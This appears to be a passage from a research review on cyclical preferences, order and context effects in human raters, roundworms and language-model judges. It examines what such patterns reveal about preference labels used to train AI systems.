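
Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated answers to separate preferences from mistakes. He found convincing evidence of cyclical preferences in three of the 11 sets, held by an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of students. All three cycles ran opposite to the likelier-winner cycle, which no student repeated in any of these sets. Across all 11 sets, the average estimate for the opposite cycle was 18%.

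The 51% estimate for the set above is the least secure, because Birnbaum's model fitted those answers poorly but fitted the other two sets well. Thirty-three students showed the cycle only the first time, compared with 13 who showed it only the second time. The ranking task in between may have caused the change, since it forced students to put the lotteries in a transitive order.

The experiment therefore suggests that the right lotteries can produce cycles in a substantial minority of people, but that hardly anyone follows the rule that inspired the design. Selective integration doesn't explain the main cycle either. A rater who applied it to the three prizes in the order shown would rank Z above X and X above Y, whatever her value of w.

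Birnbaum thinks the results fit better with regret theory, in which people compare what they would get with what they would have got from the other option, and give extra weight to large differences. In one version, the rater matches the prizes by position, raises each to the power of 0.4 to get its utility, and raises the differences in utility to the power of 1.3. Each lottery gets the points for the positions where its prize is higher:

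| Choice | Points for the first | Points for the second | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 0.69 | 0.95 | Y |
| Y or Z | 1.05 | 1.30 | Z |
| Z or X | 0.98 | 1.07 | X |

This is the same cycle the students showed. But different values of the model's two powers can produce six of the eight possible patterns of preference for these lotteries, so the match is only weak support for the model.

If regret is the right explanation, the students probably compared only the prizes that lined up on the screen. The lotteries were independent, so a prize of 27 from Z could occur with any of the prizes from X. Under Birnbaum's model, someone who considered all nine combinations would not produce this cycle, but someone who compared only the three aligned pairs could. Rearranging the prizes would test this, because it should change the choices only of people who match prizes by position. Birnbaum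 notes that Butler and Pogrebna seem to have kept the prizes in the same positions throughout.

### Whether brain damage increases cycles

If limited processing causes cycles, people with tighter limits might produce more of them. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) studied people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the medial temporal lobe important for memory. They asked 31 people with epilepsy and this damage, 30 with epilepsy originating elsewhere in the brain, and 30 healthy people to choose between chocolate bars. As a control task, participants also picked the larger of two numbers.

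| | Intransitive choices, chocolate bars | Intransitive choices, numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Medial temporal damage | 6.07% | 0.50% |
| Epilepsy elsewhere | 3.37% | 1.00% |
| Healthy | 2.75% | 0.14% |

Among the 16 patients with suitable brain scans, those with more hippocampal damage made more intransitive choices (a rank correlation of 0.68). The patients were slower than the other groups, so haste does not explain their results. But the number task was much easier than the chocolate task, and Enkavi and colleagues acknowledge that the patients might have trouble with difficult choices of any kind.

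In a simulation, replacing 30% of each bar's value with random error was enough to match the patients' rate of cycles. In all three groups, slow choices were more likely to form part of a cycle, as one would expect if most cycles were mistakes on near-ties. The study therefore does not show that damage makes people's preferences cyclical.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) examined more directly whether the preferences themselves were cyclical. The ventromedial frontal lobe, at the lower front of the brain, is active when people judge how much they value something. Earlier studies had found that people with damage there produced more cycles, and some researchers had suggested that these patients no longer chose according to value. Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with this damage, 10 with other frontal damage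 and 20 healthy people, using artworks, chocolate bars and gambles.

In one set of choices, each pair appeared once. The researchers ranked the options by how often each person chose them, then counted the choices that contradicted this ranking. These made up 9.9% of choices for people with ventromedial damage and 5.7% for healthy people, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The rate was 9.1% for people with other frontal damage, so the effect did not seem specific to one region.

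In another set, each person chose 15 times between the two options in each pair. None of the 39 tests on people with ventromedial damage found a significant violation of the triangle inequality, compared with five of the 60 tests on healthy people and one of the 30 on people with other frontal damage. Yu and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which the ventromedial group differed from the other two groups only in having noisier evidence. They conclude that the damage makes preferences unstable but leaves them transitive.

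That conclusion is plausible, but noise also makes a real cycle harder to detect. Someone with a stable cyclical preference who chose wrongly 35% of the time would follow the cycle on 65% of trials. The three rates would add up to 1.95, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

More importantly, neither study used options designed to produce cycles. Selective integration creates a systematic cycle only when the options' advantages form a circle, as they do in the holiday example. With ordinary chocolate bars, more noise should mainly produce more accidental cycles, and both studies' results are consistent with this. Whether brain damage makes people more prone to shortcuts that cause systematic cycles remains untested.

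### Cycles in worms

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can also choose in cycles. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues placed 100 to 200 worms at a time in the centre of a dish and counted how many went towards each of two attractive chemicals (*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, 2019). They tested 28 options, mostly different doses of seven chemicals, in all 378 possible pairs.

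The worms usually behaved as if they had a single scale of value. In more than 85% of pairs, they preferred the option that attracted more worms when offered alone. But at certain doses, they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

Differences in taste among the many worms pooled in these figures could in principle have created the cycle, but probably didn't. The worms were genetically identical, and when the researchers retested the few that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl, most went to diacetyl. Worms with a lasting preference for trimethylthiazole should have chosen it again.

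The researchers traced the cycle to an interaction between the smells. When diacetyl filled the dish at a moderate concentration, the worms avoided trimethylthiazole instead of approaching it. Filling the dish with trimethylthiazole had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl.

One lopsided effect of this kind is enough to create a cycle. Suppose three smells score 6, 5 and 4 on their own, but the third lowers the first's score by 3 whenever the two appear together. The first beats the second by 6 to 5 and the second beats the third by 5 to 4, but the third beats the first by 4 to 3. The worms also showed a milder interaction between trimethylthiazole and isoamyl alcohol.

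Much of the effect seems to happen in one pair of sensory neurons, called AWA, which respond to both diacetyl and trimethylthiazole. Diacetyl weakened their response to trimethylthiazole. Worms whose AWA neurons did not work avoided trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl, which suggests that other neurons drive weak avoidance and that AWA normally overrides them. Mutants without the AWA receptor for diacetyl stayed attracted to trimethylthiazole even when diacetyl was present.

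A cycle is therefore not evidence of deliberation, or of anything most people would call a mind. It also does not require noise late in processing or a wish to save effort, since in the worm it seems to begin in the sensory neurons.

Having few neurons does not make cycles common either. Iwanir and colleagues could confidently classify 243 sets of three different chemicals, and only 3% of these were cycles. In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) tested a different kind of consistency: whether adding a third smell changed the worms' preference between two others. In most cases it did not. The preference changed when the neurons that detected the third smell also detected only one of the original two. In both studies, inconsistent choices depended on how smells shared the worm's sensory neurons.

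## Effects of presentation order and surrounding options

A person's choice between two options can depend on which comes first, what the person compared a minute earlier, and what else is on the screen. None of these would affect a program that scores each option separately and picks the higher score. In an *order effect*, the position or timing of the options changes the choice. In a *context effect*, the choice between two options changes because of other options that the rater sees with them or has seen before them.

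An effect of presentation order or surrounding options is evidence against any source of judgments that scores the two options separately, even a noisy one. Position does not affect the B-Pref programs that use Boltzmann sampling or flip some answers, just as it does not affect an exact program.

### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

Let r₁ be the score of the option that the rater sees first and r₂ the score of the other. An order term γ shifts the comparison by a constant:

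P(first) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + γ),

where σ is the logistic function. A positive γ favours the first option and a negative γ favours the second. The table shows how often a rater with γ = 0.2 picks the better option in each position.

| Gap in score | Better option first | Better option second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 76.9% | 69.0% | 7.9 points |
| 2 | 90.0% | 85.8% | 4.2 points |
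| 4 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 0.7 points |

The same small push matters most near a tie, where the logistic curve is steepest.

To measure γ, an analyst needs judgments of pairs in both orders. Suppose raters choose a 62% of the time when it comes first and 52% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.49 and 0.08. Half their sum, 0.285, is the gap in score, and half their difference, 0.205, is γ. If a had always come first, any gap and γ that add up to 0.49 would fit equally well. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) likewise points out that a single-order design cannot identify a position effect in language models.

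A researcher who has randomized and recorded the positions can check for an order effect more quickly by counting how often the first option wins. If it wins 550 of 1,000 near-ties, that result is about 150 times as likely with γ = 0.2 as with no order effect. On pairs with a gap of 2, the same γ would make the first option win only 52% of the time, so equally strong evidence would require more than five times as many labels.

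### Order effects in ratings of AI answers

Few researchers have measured order effects in people who compare AI answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest figures. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Most of the imbalance was in slight preferences. Annotators slightly preferred Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, while they more strongly preferred Response 2 in 23.1% and Response 1 in 21.7%.

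This pattern is consistent with a bias towards the more recent response that mainly affects close calls. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Separate helpfulness ratings also favored the second responses, by 39.3% to 33.9%, which suggests that these responses may have been better. However, annotators rated both responses before choosing between them, and an order effect could have influenced both the ratings and the choices.

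*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time when positions were random, while three language models favoured it. The human figure is evidence against an order effect only if the researchers shuffled the responses before people judged them. Shuffling them afterwards would bring the figure close to 50% however strongly people had favoured one position.

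In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), twelve students and researchers made 18,576 judgments of where an advertisement should go in an AI answer. The team randomized which version came first and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an order term and a separate allowance for ties. They also arranged each annotator's tasks so that the same product never appeared in consecutive questions. When they split the conversations in half at random, both halves gave nearly the same average preferences. Individual labels could still have order effects, because randomizing the order makes those effects largely cancel in the averages.

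The obvious test for order effects is to show a person the same pair again in reverse order. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, avoided this because annotators might remember the sentences or their earlier judgments. Memory may be less of an obstacle than this concern suggests, since *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators do not notice when experimenters swap the preference they have just expressed. But someone who misses the swap might still recognize the sentences, so a long gap between the two showings would be sensible.

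*Bias by Necessity* (2026) provides some evidence about order from a different kind of task, in which people estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, or anchor, either before or after the relevant information. Estimates were closer to the anchor when it came first, averaging 0.51 rather than 0.68 on an index where 0 means equal to the anchor and 1 means as far from the anchor as the true value is. The paper gives a standardized effect of 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79, so the size is uncertain. The anchor had more influence when it came first, whereas judgments in HelpSteer2 leaned towards the second response, so γ may not have the same sign in every task.

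### Carry-over from one judgment to the next

A rater's previous answer can also influence the next one. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to avoid making the same decision twice in a row, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. PBS's *How gambler's fallacy affects your decision making* describes the bias as slight.

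Chen and colleagues favor the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, the belief that chance rarely produces streaks. A judge who has just granted asylum twice may feel that a third deserving case is unlikely. They found that the effect was stronger after longer streaks, when successive cases were similar or close together in time, and when decision-makers were less experienced or had less incentive to be accurate. They could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weak.

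Labelling AI answers often involves many similar decisions in quick succession, so these conditions are a reason to look for the effect there. To include it in the model, let y be 1 if the rater chose the first option last time and −1 if they chose the second:

P(first) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + γ + κy).

A negative κ makes the rater tend to alternate between the first and second options. With κ = −0.1 and no general order effect, a rater facing a tie picks the first option 47.5% of the time if they picked the first in the previous comparison, and 52.5% if they picked the second. Detecting this requires labels in their original sequence.

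The two explanations have different consequences for pairwise judgments. If an excellent pair makes both answers in the next pair look one point worse, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the choice. A simple contrast effect therefore doesn't change pairwise labels, although it could change the outcome of an asylum case. A reluctance to pick the left-hand answer three times in a row can still change the labels, because it doesn't affect both answers equally.

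Other influences can last longer than one judgment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions may change what annotators notice and tolerate. In an experiment reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared 15 pairs of self-driving-car videos, and changing their beliefs about the car's abilities beforehand changed which videos they preferred.

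### What a third option can do

Researchers have mostly studied context effects by adding a third option, or *decoy*, to a choice between two. Three effects recur:

- In the *attraction effect*, the decoy is worse than one option in every respect but not worse than the other in every respect. Its presence makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it.
- In the *compromise effect*, the decoy is more extreme than the existing options. People become more likely to choose the option that is now in the middle.
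- In the *similarity effect*, the decoy closely resembles one option and is about as good. People become less likely to choose the option it resembles.

The Boltzmann model allows none of these changes in relative popularity, because the ratio of the choice rates for a and b is exp(β(r(a) − r(b))) regardless of which other options are available.

Differences in taste can produce the similarity effect even when everyone has a consistent ranking. Suppose half of a group wants an apple and half wants a cake. If we add a second, almost identical cake and the cake lovers split evenly between the two, the first cake's share falls from 50% to 25% while the apple keeps its 50%.

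Fixed tastes cannot produce the attraction effect. If each person picks their favourite, a new option can take choices away from the existing ones but cannot add to them. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment by Huber and colleagues in which 93 participants chose with and without a decoy, two weeks apart. The option that beat the decoy gained nine percentage points in choice share when the decoy was added.

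Douglas Wedell used a more controlled design. One of his problems offered an 83% chance of $12 or a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. In one version the decoy was a 78% chance of $10, worse than the first gamble in both probability and prize. In the other it was a 62% chance of $13, worse than the second gamble in both. On about 20% of such problems, people switched between versions, each time choosing the gamble that beat the decoy. They made the opposite switch less often, whereas random errors would produce both switches equally often. The difference disappeared in a control condition where the decoy was no closer to one gamble than to the other.

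However, the attraction effect does not require a limited mind. Suppose a program gives each gamble one point for each rival with a lower chance of winning and one point for each rival with a lower prize. With the first decoy, the 83% gamble scores 3 and the 67% gamble scores 2. With the second decoy, the scores are reversed. The program shows the attraction effect every time, without noise or memory.

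### How context enters a choice between two options

Context can influence raters even when they see only two options at a time, because they remember earlier pairs. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson distinguished this background context from the options currently on offer. In their theory, a beer becomes more appealing if the beers a person saw earlier were more expensive.

The options a rater has already seen can change her choice between two answers by changing how much each attribute seems to matter. Suppose one answer is 2 points more accurate than another but 3 points less clear, and she judges each difference relative to the range she has recently seen. If accuracy has varied by 4 points and clarity by 10, the more accurate answer leads by 0.5 to 0.3. If accuracy has varied by 10 points and clarity by 4, the clearer of the same two answers leads by 0.75 to 0.2.

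Earlier pairs can also make a price look good or bad. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) illustrates this with three cars. The first costs $25,000 and gets 25 miles per gallon, the second costs $35,000 and gets 35, and the third costs $42,000 and gets 36. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 when moving from the first car to the second, but $7,000 when moving from the second to the third. Someone who has just compared the second and third cars may find $1,000 cheap.

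An analyst can test whether earlier pairs affect later choices by randomly assigning raters to different earlier pairs and then showing everyone the same pair. If the groups' choice rates on that pair differ by more than chance would explain, differences in taste are not responsible, because randomization balances them across the groups.

### Why a noisy judge should use the context

Howes and colleagues argue that a rater who can't calculate values exactly should let the decoy influence her. Suppose the values of a, b and d come from the same distribution, and she knows only that b is better than d. Of the six equally likely rankings, three remain: b-a-d, b-d-a and a-b-d. Option b beats a in two of the three, so choosing b will be right two thirds of the time, compared with half the time if she had to guess without d.

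The same reasoning applies when d appeared in an earlier pair. If the rater remembers that b was better than d, she has a reason to favour b over a. If b has beaten n other options and she knows nothing else, the probability that b is better than a is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 80% after three wins. When an answer appears in several comparisons, the rater could therefore favour it for its earlier wins as well as its quality.

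Howes and colleagues also built a fuller model, in which a rater makes a noisy estimate of each gamble's expected value and separately notes which gamble has the higher chance of winning and which has the higher prize. She then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both kinds of information. In simulations, this rater earned more than one who used the noisy estimates alone, and she showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. When the researchers removed the noise from her estimates, the attraction effect disappeared.

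Under the model, the decoy's effect should shrink if time pressure makes people misread which option has the higher chance or prize, because the decoy then provides less useful information. Jonathan Pettibone gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to look at three options, and the attraction and compromise effects were weaker when people had less time. A tighter time limit can therefore remove a sign of limited processing, so the lack of context effects in hurried labels isn't evidence that a program produced them.

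The two-thirds argument assumes that b and d are independent draws. In his experiment, Wedell designed each decoy to be worse than a particular gamble, so someone who knew this would learn nothing about the gamble from its beating the decoy. People might still use a habit that works in everyday life, where options usually aren't designed this way. But then the claim is that the habit is optimal on average in the world, which is much harder to test than whether it is optimal in the experiment.

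### Where the attraction effect disappears

The attraction effect seems to depend heavily on how people see the options. Frederick and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 participants, in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs of hotel rooms or chose between fruit, among other things. The decoy raised the share of the option it was supposed to help in only three studies, by at most five percentage points. In another, adding a bottled water with an off-putting name lowered the share of the better-known spring water from 70% to 52%.

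The researchers then showed the same gambles in different formats. Some people saw the chance of winning as a number, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel. The table shows the share who chose the riskier gamble before and after the researchers added a decoy worse than that gamble.

| Participants | Chances as numbers | Chances as wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 507 | 14% to 28% | 24% to 26% |
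| 791 | 21% to 37% | 34% to 35% |

In a further study with 511 people, writing down the chances as numbers before choosing did not bring the effect back. Layout may also matter, because Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling found that simple changes to the display could reverse the effect.

Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the attributes partly explain who reverses a choice. Howes and colleagues, citing work by Farmer, Warren and colleagues, report that the effect weakens as the gap in expected value grows. Like order effects, it is therefore easiest to find when the options are nearly tied.

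Raters who compare AI answers usually read prose or watch clips, and few see a table of numerical attributes. The results for drinks and photographs therefore suggest that the classic attraction effect may be weak in their labels.

Other kinds of context may still matter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues. They found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic, leaning in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

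### Errors that persist

An order effect is an error that recurs, whereas the Boltzmann model draws a new error for every choice. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. Given the lengths of the routes, the Boltzmann model still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones.

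Laidlaw and Dragan instead suppose that a person draws a whole *policy*, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and then sticks to it. The probability of a policy π is

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Good policies are more likely, but someone who draws a slightly bad one will keep making the same mistake. After four days of route A, the model predicts A again.

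For a single pair of equally good options, a policy is just a fixed probability of choosing a. Every policy earns the same reward, so the prediction depends on the distribution of policies. Laidlaw and Dragan mostly use one that favours probabilities near 0 or 1. Under that distribution, a rater who has picked a on all k previous occasions picks it again with probability (k + 0.2)/(k + 0.4). This probability is 86% after one choice and 95% after four, compared with 50% under the Boltzmann model.

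Twenty answers from one such rater about a tied pair therefore provide about as much information about the average choice rate across raters as 1.4 answers from different people.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. Their own model adapted to each player within three minutes, which let it predict almost as well as a model trained on other people's games. This is good evidence that the players' errors persisted, though choosing a move in a game differs from comparing two answers.

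The researchers could call a repeated bad move an error because they knew the goal of the game. An analyst with only preference labels usually can't tell whether a repeated choice is an error. If half the raters always pick a and half always pick b, they may have different tastes, or they may be making different persistent mistakes. The model also doesn't identify the cause of persistence, which could be habit, a consistent bias or limited computation.

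### Missing positions and programs with memory

Randomizing positions keeps the order effect from biasing the average comparison, but anyone who doesn't have the positions can't see the effect. Take a rater with a strong order effect, γ = 1, and a pair with a gap of 1. She picks the better option 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. An analyst who sees only the average, 69%, will think she has no order effect and will underestimate her β by about 20%. Publishing the position and sequence number of every label would prevent this mistake.

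Even a recorded order effect may come from a simple program. If the code picks the first option unless the second scores strictly higher, the first option wins every exact tie. This pattern is easy to recognize because it disappears when the scores differ at all, while the effect of γ fades gradually. Language-model judges are harder to rule out. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that their position bias, like the effect of γ, is strongest when the answers are close in quality.

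A program that records earlier pairs can imitate the other effects. It could subtract a little from the score of whichever position won last time, divide each attribute by its recent range, or give a bonus to previous winners. If its designer gave it a person's values of γ and κ, the likelihood ratio between the program and the person would be 1 on these patterns, however many labels the analyst collected.

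## Language-model judges and the detection of human raters from their labels

A language-model judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Nobody designs these judges to imitate human limits, but they can favour the answer in one position, contradict themselves on close pairs and occasionally choose in cycles. Finding these patterns in a file of labels therefore doesn't show that people produced the labels.

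### Cycles in two older judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. The judges compared answers that other language models had given to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, twice per order, and recorded the probability the judge gave each verdict. They averaged the four results and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

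A set of three answers counted as non-transitive if the verdicts formed a cycle or if a tie made them inconsistent, as when a judge prefers a to b and b to c but rates a and c as equal. The table shows the percentage of instructions with non-transitive verdicts, first with the tie rule and then without it. Exact ties are rare without the rule, so nearly all the non-transitive cases in the columns without it are full cycles.

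| The three models that wrote the answers | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One clearly best, the other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| One clearly worst, the other two close | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

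GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models were close in quality, as one would expect if near-ties cause cycles. Its highest rate, 2.86%, is similar to the 3.4% of triads on which Kattner and Gast's participants cycled when comparing paintings, so an analyst can't identify a human rater from a cycle rate of a few per cent. The similar rates do not show that the model and the participants were equally consistent, because the tasks were different and each GPT-4-Turbo score averages four calls.

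GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo only when ties are included. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the answers swapped places. Averaging the opposite verdicts from the two orders gives about 0.5, which creates a tie. Xu and colleagues suggest that the small preferences left after averaging reflect other fixed biases, such as favouring longer answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, because length puts all the answers on a single scale.

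Position bias also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations of transitivity. When all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three verdicts in both orders for 217 instructions, and only one of these was non-transitive. The other 588 instructions included 67 non-transitive cases. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's criteria must also be partly non-transitive, since some violations remain when its verdicts don't depend on order, but for this set of models only one such violation remains.

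Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44%, compared with showing each pair in one random order. The reduction was smallest when all three models were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased non-transitivity because it produced so many ties. Xu and colleagues conclude that swapping positions helps stronger judges, although GPT-4-Turbo was the only stronger judge they tested.

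When GPT-4-Turbo was asked to reason step by step before judging the three closely matched models, the number of instructions with fully order-consistent verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but non-transitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153. Without the tie rule, non-transitive cases still rose from 23 to 47.

The scoring method may account for part of this increase. A judge that has written out an argument may be almost certain of its verdict. If it reaches opposite verdicts in the two orders, the verdicts nearly cancel, and the result either counts as a tie or is a tiny preference in an arbitrary direction. Three such preferences among three items would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

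When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, the win rates among 20 models contained no cycles. A published ranking of models can therefore look consistent even if the judge's choices conflicted on many individual instructions. A cycle appeared when the researchers used one call per pair in a random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

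### Position bias in newer judges

Some of the strongest judges now show very little position bias. In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from different models. They showed each pair of answers in both orders. The share of verdicts for the first answer differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 3 8B. They had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models might do better in normal use.

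A judge can favour neither position overall and still change its verdict when the two answers swap places. Norman and colleagues measured this for 16 judges. The median share of verdicts changed was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

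A model with little position bias on one task may have much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model from 2025, was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that it strongly favoured the second text when comparing summaries. Of 908 cases where its verdicts in the two orders conflicted, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position effect on the same task.

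The newest results come from Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also published in October. Their five judges from 2026 were Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) and Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba). On 439 pairs, these judges rarely changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. To separate position bias from ordinary noise, the researchers also sent each original prompt twice. They measure bias as the percentage of verdicts that change after a swap minus the percentage that change after a repetition, so a judge with rates of 12% and 3% has a bias of 9 percentage points.

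Every pair in that test had one answer already labelled as better. If that answer was much better in most pairs, the test would miss a bias that affects only near-ties.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (September 2026), Brocai and Becker tested near-ties directly with six smaller judges. One task was to pick the easier of two school texts, using 200 texts that teachers had compared. The other used 200 student essays that people had graded. The first two columns of figures show how often each judge gave the same verdict in both orders of presentation, for the quarter of school-text pairs that people rated closest and the quarter they rated furthest apart. The last two columns cover only the pairs on which the judge's verdict depended on order.

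| Judge | Same verdict, close pairs | Same verdict, distant pairs | Favoured first position, school texts | Favoured first position, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 86% |

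All six judges were less consistent on close pairs, as people are. GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistency on these pairs was mostly an order effect, and its direction depended on the task. The model favoured the first text on 97% of the inconsistent pairs in one task and the second on 97% in the other. Brocai and Becker argue that the Bradley-Terry model predicts lower consistency on close pairs and that such inconsistency does little harm to a ranking. But under Bradley-Terry, inconsistent verdicts should favour each position about equally often, so it does not explain GPT-5.4-mini's order effect.

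None of the six judges produced a full cycle in either task. However, Brocai and Becker treated a pair as tied whenever the judge changed its verdict after the pair's order was reversed, so a cycle counted only if all three verdicts stayed the same in both orders. By that standard, GPT-4-Turbo would have had only one cycle in 805 instructions on Xu and colleagues' closest set of models. Almost all the violations Brocai and Becker found involved ties, usually two ties and one clear preference. An analyst who saw each pair in only one order could still find cycles in these judges' labels.

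### Whether a language-model judge is a bounded rater

Some of the randomness in a language-model judge's labels comes from the temperature T, which its operator sets. The model gives each possible next word a score z and picks that word with probability proportional to exp(z/T). If the judge answers with a single letter, A or B, its choice between them follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/T. A higher temperature makes its choices more random, and at 0 it should always pick the letter with the higher score.

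Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language-model judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. The added noise comes from random sampling, like the noise in a simulated teacher's labels, and does not reflect a cognitive limit.

Order effects need a different explanation, because they persist at a temperature of 0. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias in Norman and colleagues' study, but also the highest agreement between repeated runs, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A nearly deterministic judge like this will look noisy on near-ties if someone swaps the answers, but not if they repeat the same prompt.

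Limited processing is a plausible cause of the order effects. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which assign a probability to each allowed answer in a single pass without writing any text. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. At least one of them, Perplexity Decider, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly showed the bias when it wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The extra processing may explain the difference, although Perplexity Decider had also received further training. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts also depended less on order when it reasoned step by step.

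The increase in cycles after step-by-step reasoning is harder to reconcile with this account. In Navarro-Martinez and colleagues' model of people who stop deliberating early, unlimited deliberation removes cycles. If GPT-4-Turbo cycled because it hadn't considered the answers long enough, reasoning should have made it cycle less.

Judges could also have learned these habits from people. Developers train language models on human writing and often on human preferences, so a model trained on labels from raters who favoured the second answer could learn to favour it too. A developer can counteract this by including each training pair in both orders with the same winner. Simple imitation doesn't easily explain why closely related models differ so much. In Norman and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 points from an even split, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away. But the two models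 may have had different training data, and human order effects may also vary between tasks.

There is some evidence that judges can learn non-transitivity from labels. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Max to compare answers from 14 models and trained a smaller judge on its verdicts. They then removed the roughly 20% of verdicts that conflicted with a consistent ordering and trained a second judge on the rest. Their measure of non-transitivity was 64.28% for the first judge and 50.50% for the second.

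These percentages are much higher than the rates in the other studies because Yu and colleagues count an answer as non-transitive if it belongs to any group whose members are linked in a loop by wins or ties. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently but ties the best with the worst, that one tie links all seven in a loop, and the measure is 100%. The training labels came from a language model, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn inconsistency from another judge, but not that existing judges learned theirs from people.

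A better test would train identical models, each on labels from a different group of raters whose order effects and cycle rates are already known. Imitation would be the likely cause if each model reproduced its own raters' habits, while a bias that all the models developed would more likely come from how they process the answers. The existing results are compatible with both causes, and a judge could be imitating people on one task and reaching the limits of its own processing on another.

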